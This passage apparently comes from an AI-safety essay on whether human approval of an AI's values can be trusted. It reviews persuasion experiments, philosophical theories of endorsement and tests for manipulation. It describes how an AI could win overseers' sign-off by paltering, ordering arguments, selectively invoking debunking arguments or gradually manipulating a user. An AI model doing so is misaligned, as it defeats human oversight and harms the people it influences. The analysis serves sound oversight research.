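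Participants without feedback could tell true claims from false ones to some extent. During the first four conversations, the AI won them over 81% of the time when it disagreed with them and was right, and 48% of the time when it disagreed and was wrong. But those who had resisted its false claims did not go on to distrust it. Participants in Liu and colleagues' experiment learned more. Claude's pull towards wrong answers weakened by about 1.6 points with each question, and people who had stayed confident in a right answer despite its arguments followed it less afterwards. Unlike participants in the other experiments, they had money at stake, which may have made them more alert.

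Even participants who realised the adviser was unreliable couldn't tell why. In the first experiment, Jones and colleagues asked people whether an adviser that had been wrong four times was making mistakes or following instructions to mislead. Participants judged the two explanations about equally likely. An overseer who mistakes deliberate deception for honest error may correct the facts and continue to trust the AI.

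Jones and colleagues then pooled the conversations in which the effect of the adviser's record could be separated from the effect of its current claim being true. When the AI disagreed with someone, it won them over 81% of the time if it was right and 71% if it was wrong. Nearly all of this gap came from confident people. The estimated advantage of being right was about one point among participants 50% confident in their own answer and about 17 points among those 90% confident. This analysis was exploratory, but it would explain why true and false claims were equally persuasive on average in the conspiracy experiments, which admitted only people who were unsure.

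True claims had the advantage because people who were confident and right were harder to persuade than people who were confident and wrong. At 90% confidence, the AI persuaded an estimated 60% of those who were right and 77% of those who were wrong. Confidence alone was a poor guide to accuracy, since 45% of answers given with at least 90% confidence were wrong, though the researchers had deliberately picked difficult questions. People who rated themselves as more expert in a subject started out more accurate in it but were no harder to persuade, while people who enjoy effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade.

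The advantage of true claims also seemed smaller when an AI did the persuading. In the fourth experiment, human persuaders won people over 65% of the time when they argued for the truth and 33% when they argued for a falsehood. The figures for the AI were 78% and 63%. The difference between the two gaps could be chance, but a plausible reason is that people argue badly for things they believe to be false, as Jones and Bergen's point about the disadvantages of defending weak positions would suggest. When human persuaders had to argue against their own answer, they succeeded 74% of the time if their assigned answer was true and 26% if it was false. When they argued for their own answer, the figures were 56% and 43%.

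Language models showed a little of the same tendency. They abandoned their assigned position in 8% of conversations when it was false, and in only one of 1,467 when it was true. When Jones and colleagues excluded those conversations from the pooled analysis, the AI's overall truth advantage was no longer statistically significant, though the effect of people's confidence remained. All of these cases came from GPT-4.5, which the first three experiments used. GPT-5, used in the fourth, never abandoned its position in 702 conversations. This may partly reflect a change in the questions, but models that follow instructions more faithfully may also be less likely to give up when arguing for something false.

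These results are also hard to apply to an AI arguing about its own values, because the true answer was usually the one the AI would have given if asked directly. An AI may argue better for whatever it is already inclined to say, and Jones and colleagues could not separate that effect from the effect of truth. If an AI had absorbed bad values in training, the same tendency would help it argue for them.

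### Misleading with true statements

GPT-4o misled people even when it was instructed to be truthful. In the first three conspiracy experiments, most of what it told people in support of the theories was accurate. Costello and colleagues found that even in the quarter of these conversations with the highest average accuracy, belief in the theories rose by 10.7 points in the first experiment, 11.5 in the second and 5.1 in the third.

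They explain this as paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. Suppose someone wants to suggest that a government covered up a chemical leak. He can point out that officials classified the report, that the plant's director left within a month, and that the ministry refused to answer a local doctor's letters. All of this could be true, but he leaves out that officials classify every report on that plant, that the director had announced her retirement a year earlier, and that the letters were about something else.

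Costello and colleagues distinguish local truth, the accuracy of each claim, from global truth, the accuracy of the conclusion the claims support. An overseer who checks an AI's statements one by one tests only local truth. Paltering, or misleading people with true statements, is also hard to identify. When Jones and colleagues had two people label features of the advisers' conversations, they agreed least about which statements were misleading. The advisers rarely used misleading statements without false ones, but they were allowed to lie. An AI trained never to state a falsehood would have to rely on paltering alone to get a bad proposal approved.

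### What carries over to moral claims

None of these experiments measured a truth advantage for moral claims. Jones and colleagues are unsure whether their results extend to politics and ethics, where people hold strong views tied to their identity. Costello and colleagues left value judgements out of their fact-check because nobody can verify them as one verifies a date. An experimenter has to know which side is right to measure a truth advantage, and contested moral questions have no agreed answers.

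However, moral arguments have factual premises, and the experiments are relevant to those. Suppose an AI proposes that medical chatbots should not volunteer a grim prognosis. It argues that people who hear such news suffer months of distress, that few of them change their treatment because of it, and that sparing someone distress matters more than telling them something they haven't asked about. Researchers can check the first two claims. If those claims were false, reviewers with relevant experience might resist them, and a rule against inventing evidence would help. No study can settle the third claim, which is about how to weigh distress against knowledge, so a reviewer could verify every fact in the argument and still be wrong to accept its conclusion.

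Paltering would also be harder to prove. The AI could describe the patients' distress at length and leave out those who spent their last months differently because they knew. A reviewer who thinks knowing matters a great deal would call this a serious omission, while one who thinks it matters little might say the AI had left out a detail. In the chemical leak case, the missing facts change how likely the cover-up is, and anyone can see that they are relevant. In a moral argument, a fact's relevance can depend on the weighing that is in dispute.

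Some moral errors may still come out in conversation because they lead to contradictions, as false answers in the quiz experiments sometimes did. One question described a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day and asked when it would be half as big as on day 10. Models that had to defend day 5 gave up in 54% of conversations, because the arithmetic plainly gives day 9. Similarly, a moral principle can turn out to permit something that a reviewer is sure is cruel. This gives moral argument some of the asymmetry that Alexander hoped for. But a contradiction doesn't show which of the two judgements is wrong, so a skilful persuader can try to make the reviewer give up the sound one.

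Experiments on moral dilemmas offer a rough check on whether true moral claims persuade better. Deontology and utilitarianism cannot both be right about the cases on which they conflict, yet Lyu and colleagues' two chatbots moved people by similar amounts, each towards its own philosophy. If true moral claims were much more persuasive in conversation, and one of these philosophies were much closer to the truth, its chatbot should have done noticeably better. The comparison is weak because the two scores measure different things and both philosophies may be wrong.

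The finding about confidence is the hardest to apply to values. On factual questions, the truth advantage came from people who were both confident and right, and the researchers could identify them because they had the answers. Researchers could also find out which overseers of an AI's values are confident, and even which stay confident after hearing a strong case, but to tell which are right, they would already need to know which values are good.

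## Endorsement as evidence of good values or as their source

We have assumed so far that values are good or bad whether or not anyone endorses them, and that endorsement is a more or less reliable sign of which they are. Some philosophers hold instead that a value is right for a person because she would endorse it under the right conditions, and that there is no further fact for her endorsement to be evidence of.

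The view is attractive partly because it ties a person's good to something in her. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, points out that if her good need not be connected to her motives, it's hard to see why she should take an interest in it. The view also leaves room for mistakes, because approval given under poor conditions doesn't count. In Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), a man named Alfred wants his new puppy to be happy, unaware that it is a robot with no feelings. If he knew, he would stop caring about it in that way, so on this view its happiness was never a value for him. The view therefore depends on specifying the right conditions for approval.

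### Three accounts of the right conditions

Michael Smith, David Lewis and Mark Johnston discussed views of this kind at a symposium, *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989). In his paper, reprinted in 1999, Lewis argued that something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. For him, valuing something means wanting to want it, so a smoker who craves cigarettes but wishes he didn't does not value smoking. Conditions are ideal when a person has full imaginative acquaintance with the thing, meaning he has imagined as completely as possible what it would be like. If someone has little idea of monastic life, his opinion of it doesn't settle whether it is a value.

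Ideal-advisor theories hold that what is good for a person is what a better-informed version of her, the advisor, would want for her. Norlin (1995), reviewing a critic of these theories, says the advisor must fully comprehend, both intellectually and imaginatively, her situation and the various ways her life might go. What the advisor wants for her can differ from what it wants for itself. For example, an advisor who knows wine may prefer the expensive bottle but recommend the cheap one to a beginner who would taste no difference.

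Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, applied the idea to a very powerful AI. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he proposed that it act on what people would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up farther together, as far as those wishes converge. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* would have the AI do what most existing people would predictably want in common if they knew everything the AI knew, thought as fast as it does, considered all the arguments, knew themselves perfectly, and had better self-control or the ability to modify themselves.

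Yudkowsky's proposal is a design for an AI's aims, and a person could adopt it without thinking that extrapolated wishes make anything right. Someone who believes in independent moral facts might treat the wishes as the best available guide to those facts. Carlsmith once held the general view provisionally, in the same way, because he thought that reflecting as well as we can is all anyone knows how to do, whatever the truth about morality.

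On any of these accounts, an overseer at work is far from the ideal conditions, so her sign-off is only evidence of what she would endorse under them. The likelihood ratio applies as before, with "good" now meaning what she would endorse under those conditions. If an AI wins her approval by hiding something that would have changed her mind, she has made a mistake. There is a new difficulty if the ideal conditions themselves leave room for a persuader. One of Yudkowsky's conditions is considering all the arguments, and a persuader might sway her by choosing their order.

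### Two copies of one reviewer

Suppose a reviewer, Ruth, must settle the earlier question of whether medical chatbots should volunteer a grim prognosis. Suppose also that someone makes two exact copies of her. Both copies will hear the same two arguments in full, and neither argument contains a false statement. One argument describes the patients' distress, as before. The other describes a dying man who learned the truth too late to make peace with his brother.

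Copy A hears about the distress first and concludes that a machine should not impose suffering that nobody has asked for. The story of the brothers then moves her, but she notices that the man never asked, and decides that chatbots should answer honestly when patients do. She votes against volunteering the prognosis. Copy B hears about the brothers first and concludes that people have a right to the facts of their own lives. She then accepts the distress as a consequence of respecting that right, recommends gentler wording, and votes for volunteering the prognosis.

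Each copy drew a principle from the argument she heard first and used it to interpret the second. Neither has missed a fact or made an error of logic. Hearing both arguments again would not bring them to agree, because each already has an answer to the argument that persuaded the other.

A perfect reasoner who updates by Bayes' rule reaches the same beliefs from the same evidence in any order, just as multiplying the same numbers in any order gives the same product. The copies reached different conclusions because the arguments changed how much weight they gave to distress and to knowledge, and such changes can depend on the order of the arguments. Another listener might move halfway towards each new argument on a scale from 0 (only distress matters) to 100 (only knowledge matters). If she starts at 50 and hears about the distress first, she goes to 25 and then to 62.5. If she hears about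 the brothers first, she goes to 75 and then to 37.5. The last argument has more influence on her, whereas the first had more influence on Ruth. A persuader who knows which kind of listener he has can choose the order that produces the result he wants.

If there were an independent fact about how much distress counts against knowledge, at least one copy would have weighed the two wrongly. If endorsement is the source of value, no such fact exists, so either both verdicts are right for Ruth or one of the two orders is part of the ideal conditions. Carlsmith thinks such path dependence is a serious possibility, since so much of how people ordinarily form values depends on whom they meet and what they happen to read. Nobody knows how much of it would survive very long reflection. Lyu and colleagues led similar people to different views on moral dilemmas, but they did so with different arguments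 and in short conversations.

### Why full information does not settle it

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that accounts appealing to a fully informed person are unworkable, even though such a person would have no argument left to hear. One of his reasons, which Murphy (1999) quotes, is that the limitations these accounts remove help to give us our capacity to value things as we do. For example, part of what it is like to live in a closed religious community is not knowing much about the alternatives, so an advisor who knows them all can't know that life from the inside. The advisor could instead live through each possible life in turn, but memories of one would affect the next, and the order would matter again. If the advisor forgot each life before starting another and then recalled them all at once, it isn't clear why anyone should trust the advisor's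 judgement in that condition.

Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, considers choices such as the one between a religious and a secular life, where a person will come to value some of what she finds on either path. She doubts that the fully informed self has authority over the actual one. As Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, summarises her argument, the full information account identifies a person with her current motives and so has no proper place for the question of what kind of person to be. Beaulieu replies that a person's ideals are among her motives, so the fully informed self can take them into account. That helps Ruth only while her ideals stay the same, and the two arguments changed them, so each copy now has a fully informed self who agrees with her.

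Carlsmith adds that a being with full information would be more like a mind the size of a galaxy than a well-read friend. He imagines such a descendant of himself, whose favourite world contains intricate machines computing something it cannot explain to him, and which insists that preferring a field of happy puppies would be a terrible mistake. He can't tell whether it sees something precious or its values have gone wrong. On this view, if knowing some facts about the world can't tell a person what to want for its own sake, knowing all of them can't either, and even a fully informed advisor still has to settle conflicts between principles and intuitions.

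### Agreement, several right answers, or a ban on some influences

A defender could count only the values that every route leads to. Yudkowsky's formula includes convergence among people, and according to Arbital, nearly all extrapolated humans would probably want not to be turned into paperclips. The same test could apply to the routes open to one person. Carlsmith thinks it unlikely that many of his possible idealised selves would devote themselves to eating bricks. Both copies of Ruth would presumably reject a chatbot that lied to patients for profit. But convergence doesn't settle whether a chatbot should volunteer a prognosis, and many of the rules that reviewers must decide are like that one.

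The result also depends on which routes count. Adding a route can only shrink the set of values that all routes share. If the routes include conversations with a persuader strong enough to satisfy premise 2, then for every value, some route leads to it and another leads away from it, so no value is common to all routes. Requiring agreement among only most routes avoids this, but then someone has to decide what share of the possible routes should pass through the persuader.

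A commenter on Carlsmith's essay suggested a more cautious version, in which people improve their situation in small steps and each improved self approves the next step. Carlsmith thought it reasonable to defer to this process. It seems best suited to early, obvious improvements, such as giving people time to think without the threat of war. The commenter accepted that later steps are harder, and a long series of small approved steps can lead people to any values if the same AI proposes every step.

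Another possibility is to accept that Ruth has several right answers. Carlsmith observes that there really are bald people, even though nobody can say exactly who qualifies. In *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, Egan (2012) considers a related problem, what a theory like Lewis's should say when people's dispositions don't converge, and defends a relativist version. It may be fine for Ruth to have two defensible policies on bad news, but whoever sets the order in which she hears the arguments chooses between them. If the AI sets the order, Ruth's endorsement still makes the policy right for her, but the AI has decided which policy she endorses.

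How much that matters depends on how much the right answers differ. Overseers lose little if the AI can steer them only between two sensible rules about prognoses, but they lose a great deal if it can lead them to endorse a value they would now find monstrous, because on this view their endorsement would make that value right for them. Lewis saw a version of this problem in his own theory. He wrote that it does not quite imply that different dispositions would have made different things valuable, but "it comes too close for comfort."

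The remaining option is to disqualify endorsement produced by some kinds of influence, as everyone would if it were produced by a blow to the head. In 1979 the philosopher Richard Brandt proposed testing desires by repeated and vivid exposure to the relevant facts, without the use of prestige, evaluative language or rewards. An AI could follow all three restrictions and still influence what people endorse by choosing the order in which it presents the facts.

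Carlsmith considers a broader test, under which a process of persuasion is suspect if it would have worked whatever its content. The usual reason for the test, which also underlies Armstrong's remark and premise 3, is that such a process can't track the truth. That reason no longer applies if there is no truth apart from what people would endorse. The test is also too strict, since it would count against people's attachment to their home town, which they would have felt for whichever town they had.

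The test also lets through changes that a person would reject in advance. Carlsmith imagines a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or direct errors of logic, and an altruist who learns that it would convert her too. The novel passes the test because it works through its particular content. Before reading it she regards it as brainwashing, and afterwards she would say it had opened her eyes. Letting her earlier opinion decide would mean that nothing she reads can legitimately change her in a way she would now dislike, while letting her later opinion decide would make every successful conversion legitimate. Carlsmith calls this kind of approval "too cheap", because someone able to brainwash a person into new values could probably also get her to see the brainwashing as enlightenment. Developers collect the same kind of approval when they ask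 overseers, after long exchanges with an AI, whether they are glad to have had them.

To ban some influences, the view therefore needs an account of manipulation. It can't derive one from its own definition of rightness, because that definition already assumes the influences were acceptable.

Carlsmith concludes that no hypothetical self has final authority, and that people must in part create their values by choosing which advisers to trust. When a friend was distressed that his idealised self might turn out to be a Voldemort, Carlsmith replied that the friend could reject that self's authority. Overseers could similarly reject an AI's correct prediction that they would approve its values after hearing everything it had to say, reasonably answering that this was a fact about its effect on them. This answer gives them no standard for telling a good adviser from a bad one, but it allows them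 to decline the conversation.

### Evolution and culture as earlier influences

This may seem to trust the unpersuaded overseer too much. Evolution and upbringing shaped her values before any AI spoke to her, and neither is a method for finding out what is good. Dale and Saad (2024) examine arguments of this type in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*. They borrow a thought experiment in which you learn that somebody once gave you a pill designed to make you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia. The belief could still be true by coincidence, but you are no longer justified in holding it. If natural selection instilled our values because they helped our ancestors reproduce, we may likewise lack justification for them.

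Some of these arguments target particular values, such as selfishness, the desire for retribution, or the conviction that humans matter more than other animals. Others target all moral values at once. If one of these broader arguments succeeded and left no way to correct the errors, people couldn't make even a reasonable guess about which values to give an AI. Dale and Saad point out that telling the AI to follow the true moral theory, whatever that is, would not help, because the judgement that it should do so is also a human value under suspicion. They stress that the soundness of all such arguments is extremely controversial.

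Dale and Saad show that treating endorsement as the source of value only partly removes the worry that evolution has misled us. Nobody has that worry about etiquette, because our attitudes settle what good manners are. But suppose a person believes that wasting food is always wrong, and would give up the belief on full reflection, once she understood how it had evolved. Then her belief is mistaken by the theory's own standard, and facts about evolution are evidence against it.

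The objection is therefore right about some questions. If all reviewers share an inherited bias against minds unlike their own, they may approve a rule that ignores the interests of AIs whether or not the rule is just, and adding unpersuaded human reviewers won't correct this. The ratio of 4.5 that the hypothetical reviewers achieved on their own is an average, and their ratio on such questions could be close to 1.

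Still, evolved biases came from the conditions of ancestral life and were not shaped to help any particular AI pass review, while a persuader distorts people's judgment wherever it needs their approval. A thermometer that always reads two degrees high is less of a problem than one whose reading the seller can set. Culture lies between the two, since churches, governments and advertisers did want people to hold particular beliefs, but they pulled in different directions and few of them were arguing for an AI. A debunking argument against all human values also gives overseers no reason to prefer the AI's values if the AI learned them from people.

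An AI could use such debunking arguments selectively. It might tell overseers that their reluctance to trust it with more power is left over from tribal instinct, without mentioning that their gratitude towards a helpful assistant also has evolutionary origins. Dale and Saad's examples include a bias against digital minds that evolution might have produced whether or not such minds are inferior. An argument from that premise could be sound, but the AI would benefit from it whether or not it was. Dale and Saad also warn that an AI that revises its own values in response to debunking arguments might remain aligned after any one of them and still drift after a sequence. Overseers who heard a sequence chosen by the AI would face the same danger, since each step could look like the removal of a prejudice.

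For AIs, Dale and Saad recommend erring on the side of changing values too little, because a wrong change in a powerful system could be catastrophic, while people can correct a missed improvement later. They suggest a parliament of AIs with different moral outlooks that acts only when most or all members agree, in the hope that no single argument would sway them all. They also consider having the members reason and vote separately, because debate could lead to groupthink.

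The same caution seems sensible for overseers, but it assumes their present values do tolerable harm in the meantime. Anyone who accepts the debunking argument about animals, and thinks people are now causing vast suffering because of an inherited prejudice, would reject that assumption.

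## Telling a change of mind from manipulation

Overseers who are cautious about changing their values still have to decide which changes to accept. A legitimate correction is a change in moral view that comes from good reasons rather than manipulation. Philosophers have proposed several tests for telling legitimate corrections from manipulation, and four of them give different results for the following three people.

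The first is a cotton merchant in the 1830s who has never thought slavery was his concern. He reads an abolitionist pamphlet that describes floggings and families sold apart, and reprints newspaper notices in which slaveholders identify runaways by their scars. He decides that slavery is a crime and gives up the cotton trade.

The second is a recruit to a cult. *Unlearning Agency* (Metz, 2025) examines Heaven's Gate, whose members believed they could become aliens and travel to heaven by spaceship. Members took new names, wore identical clothes, and followed a notebook that prescribed even the size of their pancakes. A partner supervised every phone call they made on trips outside. Several men had themselves castrated to escape sexual desire, and 39 members eventually killed themselves together.

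The third, Helen, talks to an AI companion every evening for eight months. It tells her nothing false. It remembers that her brother owes her money, asks how she felt after each visit to her parents, and argues that being born into a family is a poor reason to give up her weekends. By autumn she has stopped visiting and thinks family matters less than she used to believe.

Helen is fictional, but companions like hers exist. In *Artificial Influence*, Burtell and Woodside (2023) argue that long one-to-one contact builds familiarity and allows subtler persuasion. They describe Xiaoice, a companion chatbot designed to prolong conversations. Its sessions averaged 23 turns, compared with nine in text conversations between people.

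### Endorsing the change now

The simplest test is to ask people whether they endorse the change. Harry Frankfurt published the best-known version of this idea in 1971. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), he held that people act autonomously when they want to be moved by the desire they act on, and identify with it wholeheartedly. On this view, a reluctant addict does not act autonomously, because he wishes his craving did not move him.

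The recruit passes this test. A psychiatrist who examined one of the men seeking castration called his wish "authentic, long-standing, and nonpsychotic in nature". Metz argues that members who undergo this kind of training take on the group's preferences and stop wanting separate ones. The recruit's approval is the kind that Carlsmith called too cheap, because the group that gave the recruit his new values also gave him the wish to have them. Helen also passes, since she is glad to have her weekends back.

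The merchant may fail. If his conversion ruins him, he might wish he had never opened the pamphlet, even though he has no doubt that slavery is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people can disapprove of things about themselves that are fully their own.

Asking whether people also endorse their second-order desires doesn't rule out manipulation, which could have produced that endorsement too. Many philosophers have therefore added conditions on how the endorsement came about.

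### Accepting how the change came about

In *History and Personal Autonomy* (1993), Mele quotes three conditions that John Christman set out in 1991. The first is that the person did not resist the development of the desire when she paid attention to it, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention. The second is that nothing that inhibits self-reflection explains her lack of resistance. The third is that her reflection is at least minimally rational and free of self-deception.

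A case from Mele shows why the history of a person's values seems to matter. Beth lives a balanced life until someone implants her colleague Ann's workaholic values in her overnight. Beth may endorse these values as fully as Ann does, but Ann developed them over years, while Beth had no chance to assess or resist them. Mele thinks the change is troubling because it bypassed Beth's capacity to control her own mental life.

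Cults work more slowly than this, and whether a recruit meets Christman's first condition depends on when he considers what is happening to him. If Heaven's Gate had described the castrations at its first public meeting, he would probably have walked out. But a former member of a different cult recalled, "They ask you to betray yourself so gradually that you never notice". The recruit fails the second condition more reliably. Members of Heaven's Gate had a strong reason not to reflect, because they believed that independent thought could make them lose eternity in heaven.

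The merchant passes easily, because he read at his own pace and could have put the pamphlet down. Helen is harder to judge. If someone had told her in January that she would stop visiting her parents, she would have deleted the companion. But the merchant might also have refused to read something he knew would cost him his livelihood, so objecting to the outcome in advance doesn't prove that the process was bad.

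It is fairer to ask whether Helen would have objected to how the companion was changing her mind. If she read all their conversations about her family in one sitting, she might notice that it asked about every bad visit and hardly ever about a good one. She could easily miss that pattern when the conversations were spread over many evenings.

Even then, her answer might depend on whether she was tired or had just argued with her brother. Christman acknowledged that hypothetical reactions are unreliable in this way. He also saw that people can value a result but dislike how it came about, as someone might love playing the piano but hate how she learned. Helen could resent the companion's selective questions and still, on reflection, prefer her free weekends.

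### Whether the process tracks the truth

A third test is whether the process would have produced the belief even if the belief were false. Armstrong's remark about an AI that can convince anyone of anything relies on the same idea. *You just believe that because* (White 2010) begins with someone who believes his friend's new baby is a boy because he remembers that its name is Owen. The memory both explains the belief and gives him a good reason for it.

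Other causes of belief aren't reasons for it. Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, starts from the accusation that someone believes something only because she is a liberal, a Christian or an American. Philosophers disagree about how much learning of such an influence should trouble her. Vavova argues that this should trouble her only to the extent that it gives her good reason to think she is mistaken. An irrelevant influence may also lead her to re-examine the belief and find better grounds for it.

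The recruit fails this test because isolation and pressure would have instilled the group's doctrine about spaceships whether or not it was true. Metz argues that a group could do the same damage while teaching ordinary, true beliefs, because the damage lies in how members acquire them.

The merchant's factual beliefs pass the test, because slaveholders would not have used such scars to identify runaways if slaves had not had them. His moral belief is harder to test. If slavery is wrong, it is wrong wherever people treat one another in these ways, so nobody can say what the pamphlet would have contained if slavery had been permissible. A workable substitute is to ask whether equally skilful writing could have persuaded him of the opposite. Perhaps it could have, since slavery had able defenders, but he can still ask whether they would have had to leave out the runaway notices to persuade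 him.

Caring less about one's family is neither true nor false, so for Helen the test applies only to the beliefs behind the change, such as that her brother calls only when he wants money. Applying it means finding out whether the companion would have encouraged the same belief about a generous brother. A developer can check this by running the same AI with a simulated user whose brother has repaid every loan, which is easier than working out what a pamphlet would have said in a different moral world.

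### Methods that a persuader could disclose

The last test concerns the persuader's conduct. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum argued in 2019 that manipulation is hidden influence that exploits people's weaknesses to undermine their control over their own decisions. Persuasion gives people reasons they can examine, so it can still work when the persuader is open about it.

Developers' rules are similar. Anthropic's constitution tells Claude not to exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass people's rational agency, and to appeal to emotion only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. If Claude would not be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, it should take this as a sign that something has gone wrong. OpenAI's Model Spec, its guidelines for how its models should behave, forbids them to steer users towards an agenda of their own. The 2025 versions count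 concealing relevant facts or emphasising them selectively as steering, so the rule covers misleading people with true statements as well as lying to them.

The pamphlet passes the test. It appeals strongly to emotion, but the floggings it describes are real and relevant, and its purpose is obvious. The persuasive chatbot in Teng and colleagues' experiment fails because it hid which view it was steering participants toward.

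The cult was open about some of its aims, warning prospective members that they would have to lose everything, including, in one recruiter's words, "every attachment that you have". This openness didn't make its influence legitimate. The recruit's case fails this test because the group relied on surveillance and fear, which work whether or not its reasons are any good.

Telling people the AI's aim also did little to make it less persuasive in Costello, Pennycook and Rand's experiments. People would learn more if they were told how the AI chose its arguments. Helen might react differently if she learned that the companion had drafted twelve replies each evening and sent the one most likely to keep her talking.

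The companion could also influence its user without a hidden agenda. Burtell and Woodside describe a Google engineer who was checking the company's LaMDA chatbot for discriminatory language in 2022 and came to believe that it was sentient, which Google had not intended. Similarly, a companion trained to prolong conversations may learn to discuss family quarrels because users keep talking about them. A rule against hidden agendas would not cover this, but a rule against selective emphasis might.

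### Preferences that an AI can change

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows how ordinary training could produce this kind of influence. Developers usually represent a person's preferences with a fixed reward function, which scores each of the AI's actions. Carroll and colleagues instead let the function depend on the person's state of mind, which the AI's actions can change.

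In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob dislikes conspiracy theories, so he scores the first one at −100. It turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and from then on he scores each one at +100. If each score counts as Bob gives it, the total is 0 after the second conspiracy theory and +100 after the third. An AI that maximizes this total and plans at least three steps ahead will convert him, even if nobody tells it to manipulate him.

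No policy is best by the standards of both versions of Bob. Before his conversion he wants the AI never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he later comes to like them, and afterwards he wants it always to show them, even if he later stops believing. Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story could fit the same numbers and make the influence seem desirable. If the AI showed him abolitionist pamphlets instead of conspiracy theories, Bob could be the merchant. An observer who knew only what a person preferred before and after a conversation couldn't tell which story was true.

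Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which preferences the AI should serve:

| Preferences that count | Main fault |
|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Those they end up with | Ignores any earlier objections |
| Those they start with | Can lock in early views |
| Those they would have had at each moment without the AI | Gives up on improving preferences beyond that course |
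| Current ones, if the AI leaves their development unchanged | Often allows only inaction |
| Current ones, looking one step ahead | Can still reward influence such as clickbait |
| One set chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| Every set the person could come to have, all of which must prefer the result to inaction | Often allows only inaction |

The rule of relying on the preferences people end up with is closest to asking overseers for their approval after a conversation. Carroll and colleagues think standard training on human ratings resembles this, because raters judge an answer after reading it. A model can therefore get higher ratings by flattering them or hiding information. In the example, this rule favours converting Bob even if the AI plans only one step ahead.

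Relying on the preferences people start with also causes problems. In another example, Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate being one. An AI that serves his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he became.

The last rule in the table would protect Bob, but it would also stop an AI from giving the merchant the pamphlet, because his earlier self would rather not be converted. Nora Ammann, whose work on legitimate value change Carroll and colleagues cite, warns that AI systems might cause illegitimate changes in people's values or prevent legitimate ones.

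In the model, influence is a difference between how preferences develop and how they would have developed if the AI had done nothing, so both a sound argument and a cult's training could count as influence. Carroll and colleagues also acknowledge that people in the model can object to what the AI does but not directly to being changed in a particular way. Christman's conditions concern how a change happens, so they need information that the model leaves out.

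### Screening messages

Christiano and Dai discussed a more practical defence, in which a person's own AI reads messages first and warns them about any meant to mislead. Dai asked how that AI would recognise an attacker who had told another AI to convert Christiano gradually to some moral theory without triggering his defences.

Christiano answered that recognising a manipulative message takes about as much skill as producing one. If an attacker chooses a message because it will push someone towards a conclusion, an equally capable defender can predict that effect. The defender could then measure how far the message would move the person from the judgement they would reach through idealised deliberation.

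Suppose an AI defending an overseer is trying to estimate what she would conclude about a rule after ideal deliberation, but can observe only what she actually concludes. If it has all the attacker's information, that includes the fact that the attacker's message tends to make people approve the rule. It will then give her approval less weight, just as an outsider should when the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Christiano concluded that the attacker can't shift the AI's estimate in a direction the attacker could predict, but the message can make her judgement less informative.

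This keeps the defending AI from being misled, but the overseer may still believe the message unless the AI filters it out or persuades her to discount it. If the AI overrides her mistaken approval, developers are relying on its judgement instead of hers, and need a reason other than her approval to trust it.

Christiano noted, among other complications, that nobody has defined ideal deliberation. He also thought deliberation may be better understood as something people do together, which makes it harder to distinguish from manipulation. If the order of arguments matters, as it did for Ruth's two copies, there may be several ideal judgements and so no single distance to measure.

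Dai's hardest case was an attack that looks like an ordinary conversation about philosophy. Each message is something a thoughtful person might say, but the attacker chooses the messages to lead to a particular conclusion. The messages may include a false philosophical claim that neither the listener nor the defending AI can recognise as false, because nobody knows which kinds of reasoning reliably lead to philosophical truth.

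Christiano imagined the attacker drafting several natural messages and always sending the one that most favours the conclusion. After a few messages, the defender would notice that the errors all pointed the same way. But he accepted that the defender might be unable to tell manipulation from good reasoning, because it sees only the messages the attacker sends.

Suppose ten messages in a row favour a conclusion. If the considerations were evenly balanced, an honest speaker would produce such a run about once in a thousand times. If the conclusion were so well supported that nine in ten honest messages favoured it, the run would occur about 35% of the time. The defender should therefore suspect manipulation much more in the first case than in the second. To tell which case applies, the defender needs an independent view of the question the overseer was trying to answer.

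Dai himself guessed that a filter might model what an uncompromised person would naturally say and flag anything unusual. He saw a serious problem with this. Someone who had honestly reached a surprising moral view would look like the victim of an attack, so moral progress would depend on what the filters expected. If the filters were wrong from the start, people might be unable to correct them, because a sincere proposal to improve them would also look like an attack.

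Christiano preferred judging each message by its effects to judging whether its speaker was compromised, though he accepted that in Dai's hard case his proposal would look much like the filter. He suggested that people could tell their AIs not to treat untrusted messages as evidence about what is good, and could postpone most moral deliberation until rapid technological change had passed. Overseers can only partly follow that advice, because they must decide now whether to approve an AI's values.

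### What an outside observer could apply

An auditor reviewing a developer's sign-offs would learn little by asking overseers whether they endorse their new views, as the recruit's sincere yes shows. Christman's hypothetical question is harder to ask them, because the AI has already influenced them by the time the auditor arrives. Overseers could record beforehand which methods of persuasion they would object to. Recording which conclusions they would reject would be less useful, because that record would count against any argument that changed their minds.

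The auditor can directly check the conditions for reflection, such as whether overseers can discuss the AI's arguments with people who disagree, take a week to think, and refuse without harming their careers. Metz reports that secret friendships by phone, and even banned music, have helped people escape cults by giving them a sense of themselves apart from the group. An overseer who learns about an AI's values only from that AI lacks this protection, even if the AI is always polite.

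Testing how an AI persuades is easier than testing whether it has manipulated a particular person. A developer can keep every conversation and run copies of the AI with altered facts to see whether its arguments change when they should, which nobody could do with a cult leader. If Helen's companion finds fault with every simulated family, she has good reason to distrust what it told her about her own. These tests may miss an AI that recognises a simulated user and behaves better than usual. A log of unsent drafts is useful only if the AI chose between drafts during the conversation, and it may instead have learned in training which replies win approval.

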